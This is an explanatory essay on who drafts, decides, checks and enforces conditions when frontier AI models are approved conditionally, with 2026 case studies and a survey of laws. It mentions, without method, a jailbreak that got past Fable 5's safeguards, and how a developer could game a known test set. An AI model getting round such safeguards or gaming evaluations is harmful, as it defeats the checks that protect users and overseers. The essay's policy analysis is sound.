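# Who should draft the safety conditions when an AI system is approved conditionally

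## What is conditional approval, and what does it mean to draft the conditions?

Conditional approval is permission to release a product, or to keep using it, that holds only while the holder meets stated requirements, called conditions. Regulators in several sectors grant it. A medicines agency may license a drug on condition that the manufacturer runs a further trial, and a competition authority may clear a merger on condition that the companies sell a subsidiary. Researchers and legislators have discussed conditional approval for the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, since about 2023. Either the developer or the reviewer could draft the conditions. The developer is the company that builds the AI system and seeks approval, and the reviewer is a person or body outside that company that assesses the system.

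### Approval regulation and its three verdicts

Conditions of this kind come from a regulator's power to refuse approval. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step in whole or in part. *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint for licensing frontier AI in the United States, defines it more narrowly, as a regime in which no firm may market a product until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

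The American model dates from 1938, when Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. A year earlier, a liquid medicine containing an antifreeze compound had killed more than 100 people. The manufacturer had tested it only for flavour, appearance and fragrance.

The phrase "in whole or in part" allows a verdict between yes and no. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches four verdicts a reviewer might reach, and the middle two are conditional approvals. If the model poses no severe risk, the developer releases it without extra restrictions. If the assessment finds no severe risk but leaves real uncertainty, the developer limits who may receive the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and monitors it closely for perhaps 12 months. If some uses are dangerous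 and others safe, the developer releases the model with safeguards. If the model has severe risks that nobody can confidently reduce, the developer does not release it.

The fallback is what happens if the developer and reviewer fail to agree on the terms. Under approval regulation, the fallback is no release. Where the reviewer has no veto, it is release without conditions, which gives the developer a much stronger bargaining position. A developer may also volunteer a promise, called a commitment, which is legally binding only if a statute, a contract or the approval decision makes it so.

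### Four kinds of condition

A reviewer can ask for a change before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a release gate at which a regulator could require further training of the model on different data if the tests do not show that it is acceptably safe.

A limit on use or users restricts who may use the model, or for what purpose, without changing the model itself. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accepted such a limit in June 2026 when it restricted the release of a new model at the US government's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity* (2026).

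Monitoring duties require the developer to watch the system in use and report what goes wrong. *Certified Safe*, for example, would have developers report harmful incidents and near misses to a central database. Evidence owed later is a specific result that the developer must deliver by a set date. Anderljung and colleagues, for instance, suggest repeating a light version of the risk assessment about every three months, to catch new techniques that make a released model more capable. Both are post-approval duties, because the developer meets them after release.

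A condition that requires a better safeguard can be replaced by one that limits users, which leaves the weakness in the model. In the *Certified Safe* scheme, a developer whose model cannot meet a requirement may ask to change either the model or the planned release. The developer may well prefer a narrower release, because changing the model means repeating a large share of the tests.

### Drafting, deciding, checking and enforcing

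Drafting a condition means writing its first full text. Deciding means accepting, amending or rejecting that text, and granting or refusing the approval. Checking means finding out whether the developer complies, and enforcing means acting on a breach, for instance with a fine or by withdrawing the approval. Different bodies can do these tasks, although people often assume that a regulator that decides must also have written the text. For example, a regulator can adopt a developer's text unchanged, send an outside laboratory to check compliance, and leave the fines to a court.

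At the end of September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google held all four tasks and set the limit itself, so the limit was a commitment, not a conditional approval.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, was meanwhile evaluating Gemini 4 Argon and other recent models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute looks for risks and tests safeguards, and it gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. It can learn a great deal about a model this way, but it has no say in the model's release. A month earlier, the US government had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities deemed them secure,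 according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its scoring. It scores testing before release under one heading, and approval requirements, legally required safeguards and the power to suspend or withdraw a system under another.

### Who the reviewers are, and who appoints and pays them

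| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the FDA | The legislature creates it; the government names its head | The public budget, often with fees from applicants |
| Government testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A ministry or department | The public budget |
| Private auditor | Usually the developer, unless a law gives the choice to somebody else | Usually the developer |

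Mixed forms exist as proposals. *Certified Safe* proposes a board that could accept or refuse the developer's material at every stage. The board would consist of independent machine-learning experts, senior officials of the regulator and any consultants the board asks for.

The last column of the table matters because a private auditor hired by the developer has an incentive to keep the developer's business. Publicly funded reviewers don't have that incentive, but they aren't guaranteed access to the model. For example, the British institute stated in September 2026 that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anderljung and colleagues add that any outside reviewer needs enough expertise, time and access to the model, because a shallow audit can produce false assurance.

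### The parts of a complete condition

A complete condition specifies six things: what is required, how it will be measured, who will measure it, the deadline, the consequence of failure, and how the condition can be changed later. Aviation rules show how concrete the first two can be. *Certified Safe* cites an American rule under which a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. Under another rule, the power supply for emergency lights must keep them at the required brightness for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Other documents specify who runs the test and what happens after a failure.

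Suppose a developer has built a filter that blocks dangerous requests, such as requests for help in making a weapon, and the reviewer wants the filter to keep working after release. A vague condition would read, "The developer shall maintain strong safeguards." The developer and the reviewer could sincerely disagree about whether the developer complies, and neither could prove the point. A precise version, with invented numbers, fills in all six parts.

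| Part | Invented condition |
|---|---|
| Required measure | A filter screens every request to the model and blocks dangerous ones |
| Way of measuring | The filter blocks at least 98 per cent of a hidden set of 2,000 dangerous requests, and at most 1 per cent of a hidden set of 10,000 harmless ones |
| Who measures | A government testing institute, which holds both sets |
| Deadline | Before release, every 90 days afterwards, and before any change to the model or the filter goes live |
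| Consequence of failure | The developer restricts access to vetted customers within 24 hours; if the filter fails a second test 30 days later, the approval ends |
| Procedure for change | Either side may propose new figures; the reviewer decides within 30 days and publishes its reasons |

The conditions cap the share of harmless requests that can be wrongly blocked because a filter that blocks everything would score 100 per cent on the dangerous set. Even a 1 per cent cap allows many wrongful blocks at scale. If a system receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, a filter that performs exactly at the two limits stops 98 of the dangerous requests and also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are therefore harmless. A drafter who worries about misuse will raise the share of dangerous requests that must be stopped, while one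 who worries about customers will lower the cap on wrongful blocks. With a given filter, improving one figure usually worsens the other.

The size of the test set affects how strict a condition is, even when the required blocking rate stays at 98 per cent. With 2,000 dangerous requests, a filter can miss 40 and still pass. If the requests are a random sample of the dangerous requests that matter, a filter whose true blocking rate is 97 per cent will pass less than 1 per cent of the time. With 200 requests and 4 misses allowed, the same filter will pass about 28 per cent of the time. A filter whose true rate is exactly 98 per cent will fail the larger test nearly half the time, so a careful developer would aim for a higher rate or ask for a margin.

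The institute hides the sets because a developer that knew the test requests could teach the filter to catch those and little else. *Certified Safe* similarly suggests that the regulator consider not telling the developer which experiments it will repeat, and says it could build up a private stock of its own. Test requests sent through the developer's servers end up in the developer's logs, so the institute must either replace the set afterwards or run the test on an isolated copy of the system and make sure that the copy matches what the public uses.

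The required measure has to be something the developer can actually do, and not every official demand is. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that Anthropic closed all access to certain models in June 2026, saying it could not reliably apply a restriction on foreign nationals.

*Certified Safe* generally favours numbers, but it also warns that very specific requirements can miss part of the danger while giving an illusion of safety. The invented filter could pass every test, and the model could still do harm through a kind of request missing from the test set. The paper therefore suggests that early requirements might lean towards broad principles, while regulators are inexperienced and models are poorly understood. A vague condition is then defensible as a stopgap, provided somebody has the authority to decide what it means in a particular case.

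### Conditions in the 2024 proposals

The debate over who should draft the conditions goes back to proposals for approval regulation of AI, and *Certified Safe* contains an unusually detailed division of labour. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration that licenses any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. While the developer trains the model, the developer and the regulator prepare two documents together. The regulator is mainly responsible for the list of requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer for the plan of tests that will show whether it meets them. The developer then runs the tests. Where a requirement is too abstract for a single test, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator repeats a sample of the experiments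 and judges the arguments.

If the model passes, the regulator drafts the terms of release. One document sets out where and how the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. This document can also require shutdown procedures or outside monitoring. Another covers duties after release, such as periodic tests. A breach can lead to a fine, or to suspension or loss of the approval.

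The requirements should be demonstrable (a reliable test exists or soon will), specific, and comprehensive enough that meeting all of them would justify release. *Certified Safe* does not supply the list, which it says would probably be longer than the whole report. Aviation regulators start from a long code of standard conditions, written once and attached to every approval of a given kind, and add special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 needed for the Airbus A380. An AI regulator without such a code would have to write nearly all its conditions from scratch, so the aviation comparison probably understates the work of drafting.

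Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful about applying drug-style approval to AI at all. They do not say which side should draft the conditions, but their objections bear on what any drafter could write. A drug is a fixed molecule, but an AI model changes when somebody trains it further or connects it to new software, and the regulator may never see the modified version. This is why the invented condition above calls for a new test at every change. Drug regulators also know what to measure, such as liver damage, and have long experience of how often it occurs. There are no such established indicators for catastrophic AI risks, so a drafter may be able to quantify how well a filter works but not the danger it is meant to prevent.

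They also trace the regulator's influence over testing to its veto. Firms follow its rules because they need the results to win approval. The veto no longer backs duties that remain after approval. Companies committed to 85 further studies for drugs approved in the United States in 2008. Five years later, they had completed 26 and submitted another 8 for review. The count does not show why the rest were outstanding, and some trials take longer than five years. But the companies were already selling the drugs, and withdrawing a drug is a more serious step for a regulator than refusing to approve it.

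## Who wrote the conditions on AI releases so far?

In June 2026, no US federal statute required developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, but the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market that month and let them return under conditions. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Regulators had earlier stopped ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in Indonesia until their owners promised changes. In all four cases, a public body decided when the restriction would end. The source of the conditions varied, and it is only partly on record in the American cases.

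### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair software flaws. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

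Anthropic itself had already drafted limits on who could use a model. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, recount how the company released an earlier Mythos model in April to 12 partners, then added about 40 in consultation with US security agencies. It later sent the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, and the episode damaged their trust in Anthropic. The two sides had apparently not agreed on a procedure for changing the list.

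Shortly after the June launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, or a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive also told the US Treasury Secretary. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5.21 pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, in the United States or elsewhere. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody that evening.

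Lutnick wrote the condition as a limit on users, but in practice it was a ban. Sending Anthropic a draft for comment would have revealed this. Officials may not have minded a ban, since they had asked for a withdrawal earlier the same day.

Reporters who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or similar countries would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The reports are compatible if Lutnick named a type of risk without giving evidence for it. Anthropic complained that it had received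 no specific details of the security concern.

Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control law and on a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department appeared to be treating an AI model itself as controlled technology for the first time. The department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

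Whether or not the letter was legally sound, it meant Anthropic could no longer release the models without reaching an agreement with officials. Before 12 June, the company could sell them even if officials objected. The change came just after Anthropic had filed papers for a stock market listing.

### The negotiations and the two letters

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. It was less clear what would count as dealing with them. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a much softer condition, which no tester could measure.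 A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

The softer version reflects a complaint about Anthropic's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company for not taking seriously a request to fix the problem. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything.

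Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Two days later the talks had reached an impasse, but they later revived. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Mythos 5 could return for organisations listed in an annex to the letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of these, all US institutions. Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, and he recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos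 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because limiting who could use it could stand in for the safeguards it lacked. Fable 5 stayed offline because it was meant for general use and so couldn't be limited in the same way.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter contains three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm:

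- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

The Commerce Department may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

The reported text contains two of the six parts of a complete condition, a broadly worded requirement and a consequence. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed, and that the letter has no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The undisclosed terms could include figures and deadlines. If they don't, the department would decide whether Anthropic had been proactive. The clause on changed circumstances also lets the department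 act even if Anthropic has kept every promise.

### The new classifier and CAISI's tests

Most of the public detail about the technical fix comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier is a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

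Anthropic had set Fable 5's original classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. The new classifier blocks more of them during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors over time but published no error rate. Neither its post nor the reported parts of Lutnick's letters include a cap on wrongful blocks, so the settlement's drafters seem to have left Anthropic to manage the effect on customers.

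Anthropic built the classifier to stop one known technique, and the 99 per cent figure it reported measures how well the classifier stops that technique. The result is good evidence that the repair worked, but weak evidence about methods that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, and it opened a programme for outside researchers to submit them.

According to Anthropic, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company's post does not include a test set, pass mark or result. If CAISI did reach that verdict, its praise for the old safeguards is awkward for the government, because CAISI belongs to the department that ordered the suspension. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's under secretary for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order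 came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). Published evaluations from before and after the suspension would show what had changed.

### The dispute over the risk and the procedure

Anthropic objected that Amazon's researchers had only gotten Fable 5 to do things that weaker models could already do. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. Every model it tried, at least eight, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers would have to stop launching new ones.

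Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had used it in Fable 5 to reach the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. This directly contradicts Anthropic's account, and a controlled comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models on the same tasks would do much to settle the dispute. Outside opinion mostly favoured Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that called the threat overstated. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order, AsiaOne reported. Stamos now works for an AI security company, and such companies have an interest in access to strong models.

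The government has a better argument than the one its officials made in public. Fable 5's safeguards were all that separated ordinary users from the abilities of Mythos 5, so even a harmless failure was a reason to worry about the next one. That argument supports urgent testing and repair, but it less clearly supports a worldwide ban at 90 minutes' notice.

Members of both parties criticized the procedure. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of House members sent a letter asking for the reasons for the order and whether other companies should expect the same. Kessler testified that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Christopher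 Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and by a transparent process. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the department's speed, pointing out that it had cleared Mythos 5 for its first users in only two weeks.

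### What the record shows about authorship

Lutnick signed the letters, and Anthropic built the classifier. In a longer set of promises published on 30 June, Anthropic also offered the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. It described these promises as a mixture of existing work and "our new proposals", so by its own account it drafted at least some of them.

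The company has also begun to draft a test for future disputes. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is working on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its current proposal has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily people can find the technique. Under the first criterion, a jailbreak scores low if weaker models can already do the same. Anthropic's objection of 12 June would become part of the rule. The rule may well be right, but the example shows what a party can gain by writing the first draft.

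The origin of the three commitments in Lutnick's letter can only be inferred. They overlap with Anthropic's longer list, so Anthropic may have offered them and the department may have condensed them, but officials could equally have asked for them first. Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what steps Anthropic had to take to satisfy the government over Mythos 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* likewise could not establish which changes persuaded officials to lift the remaining restrictions. It is also unclear whether officials demanded a blocking rate of 99 per cent or Anthropic simply reported what it had achieved, and who compiled the annex of approved organisations. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes Lutnick as writing that the government had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5".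 His words are consistent with joint drafting followed by a government decision, but they don't prove it.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, pressed the company for a phased release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, an article based on reporting by The Information. After OpenAI shared its plan for a limited launch, Lutnick called its chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to go ahead without the consent of more agencies. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 customers.

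OpenAI described the government's role differently inside and outside the company. Altman wrote in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The public announcement, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Most likely, OpenAI proposed names and officials accepted or rejected them, but neither text states this explicitly.

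The test results in the announcement are OpenAI's own. The company used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against its safeguards and also worked with outside testers. It concluded that the model did not reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its internal rules. It also admitted that such thresholds can't capture every way of using a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for releasing in phases. Officials had seen the model's capabilities before the launch, but the announcement reports no findings from them.

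The only government condition in the announcement is the limit on users. OpenAI named no test that the model had to pass before a wider release and gave no date beyond "the coming weeks", although Altman hoped for a broader launch a couple of weeks later. The government requested the limit rather than ordering it, but OpenAI would have found the request hard to refuse two weeks after the government had shut down its main rival's best models. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the voluntary testing procedure in President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

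OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It called the limited preview a short-term step and promised to work with the administration on a repeatable process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of an AI bill, complained that political appointees were choosing who got the newest model, company by company, without a legal basis or oversight.

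### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote out its requirements in detail. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its complaints included poor information for users, no clear legal basis for training on personal data, and no check on users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The two sides met in early April, and OpenAI offered to propose remedies.

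The authority published its own list on 12 April and set 30 April as the main deadline. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data and give people a way to correct or delete false information about themselves and to object to the use of their data. It had to base training on consent or on legitimate interest, a ground in European data law that requires balancing interests, rather than on its contract with users. It had to ask users their age as soon as the service returned, submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May and have the checks working by 30 September. The authority also required OpenAI to run a publicity campaign in the Italian media.

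Most of these items name an action and a date, which makes the list much easier to check than the three American commitments. The reviewer drafted the requirements but left OpenAI to work out how to meet them. OpenAI could choose between two legal grounds and had to design the age checks itself.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added a fuller privacy notice, an objection form and an age question. The authority welcomed the changes but continued its investigation. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros, even though the company had met the conditions for return. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

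### Grok in Indonesia

In January 2026, Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X, after people used it to make fake sexual images of women and children. Indonesia was the first country to block it, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). X restricted the chatbot's image editing and began talks with the authorities, according to the OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Pornography Concerns* (2026).

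Indonesia's government demanded that X Corp obey the country's law, and the company wrote the specific measures. ANTARA, the national news agency, reported that X Corp sent the communications minister a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for responding to incidents. On 1 February the ministry announced it was conditionally restoring access to Grok. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of monitoring online services, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". He said his office would keep verifying the measures and would block Grok again if it found violations.

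The measures, as reported, contain no figures or dates, so the ministry's main protection is its power to block the service again, much as the Commerce Department's is its power to require a licence.

The two cases provide little evidence that a regulator saves time by letting the company write the conditions. ChatGPT was back in Italy 29 days after the authority's order, and Indonesia began to restore Grok about three weeks after blocking it. But the countries applied different laws to different harms, and a gap of about a week could have many causes.

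### Who held each task

| Case | Drafting | Deciding | Checking | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department wrote the letters; Anthropic designed the new classifier; origin of the three commitments unclear | Commerce Department | Anthropic and CAISI | Commerce Department, by requiring a licence again |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | US officials asked for a limited release; who proposed each customer is unclear | US officials, customer by customer | OpenAI and outside testers | No stated penalty; export controls as an implied threat |
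| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority wrote the requirements; OpenAI designed the means | Data protection authority | Data protection authority | Data protection authority, subject to appeal in court |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | X Corp wrote the measures | Communications ministry | Communications ministry | Communications ministry, by blocking the service again |

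## What do current laws and bills say about who drafts?

As of December 2026, no US federal or state law required developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, and neither did the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. California's law has developers write their own safety measures, while the EU's rules let either developers or officials write them. Several bills in Congress would allow the government to block a model, but their published summaries rarely specify who would write the conditions if officials wanted to approve it conditionally instead.

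### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers must assess and reduce the risk themselves, but they may sell the model without permission from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can intervene afterwards, and it has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

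Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to meet the Act's ordinary duties, to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during these talks, the Commission may make them binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

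The Commission drafts the measures it requests, the developer drafts the commitments it offers, and the Commission decides in either case. A developer has good reason to offer commitments, because it can choose the wording and get the case closed. The Commission gets a remedy drafted by the people who know the model best, and it can still request its own measures if the offer is too weak. But the model normally stays on sale during the talks, so the developer loses little from delay unless the Commission uses its power to restrict the model.

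Article 93 does not specify how detailed a request must be. The Commission could tell a developer to block 98 per cent of the dangerous requests in a hidden test set, or just to repair its filter. The vaguer request would leave the developer to write most of the condition. The article also sets no deadline for the dialogue and does not require the Commission to ask outsiders about the commitments the developer offers.

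The AI Office checks compliance, and under Article 92 the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The listed grounds include failing to carry out a requested measure. They do not separately include breaching a binding commitment, so the Commission would probably have to treat such a breach as an infringement of the Act in general.

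### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Tam explains in *United States*, an overview of the American rules. A framework must cover subjects such as how the developer decides that a model has become capable of catastrophic harm and what safeguards it then applies. The developer drafts and decides on the thresholds and safeguards, which the law does not prescribe, and no official has to approve the framework.

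SB 53 makes the developer's own framework binding, although no reviewer has negotiated it. If the developer violates the framework, the state's attorney general can go to court to seek a civil penalty of up to 1 million dollars per violation. The developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can openly drop an inconvenient promise instead of breaking it. Because the penalty depends on what the developer wrote, a precise promise is riskier for the developer than a vague one.

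Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the basic design of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law. They argue that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state should trust them to design their safety practices, make them disclose the evidence and give public bodies the means to verify it. They also argue that later policies should follow, using evidence gathered under the law. They say one choice California faces is how detailed the frameworks must be. Demanding more detail would let the state influence the drafting without having to approve any model.

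New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern. Large developers write and publish their safety protocols, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states define catastrophic risk as deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. The legislature thus settles part of the content before the developer starts writing, and a framework could satisfy the definition while ignoring harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents.

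According to Tam, Illinois enacted SB 315, which adds annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028. These audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. But if the framework is weak, an auditor can only report that the company complied with it.

California passed two more laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, that concern outside checkers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Those bodies would have set the certification requirements themselves, so a private reviewer would have written the first draft. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. It left the content of safety conditions to others.

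Governor Gavin Newsom wants California to go further, and in late November 2026 he asked lawmakers to pass new safety legislation within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Under the plan, the state could order an emergency shutdown if a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that the plan would put independent evaluators in charge of ongoing oversight and let the state cap the computing power that a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research. Such a cap would be a standard condition with a figure set by the state. These were only recommendations when Wiblin described them.

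### The White House Accord

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed an executive order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

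According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, the companies promised to set up strong internal controls over what their models can do, create teams to run those controls, work with outside auditors and form an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. A company that breaches it could lose its reputation or the administration's goodwill, but the Accord imposes no fine.

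Officials from the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under the director of national intelligence, met the signatories on 3 December to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them, quoting the White House:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
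| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance with the Accord (a date the companies "will aim" for) |

It is unclear who proposed these dates. The White House says the companies "agreed" to them, while Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that the task force set the deadline for hiring auditors. Both accounts may be right if officials named a date and the companies accepted it.

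The standards are "internal", so each company presumably writes its own. The auditor must be in place a month before the standards are due, so a company could ask it to help write them. That could improve the text, but the auditor would later be judging its own work. The company would also have hired the auditor, and the committee that reviews compliance would be made up of the company's own board members.

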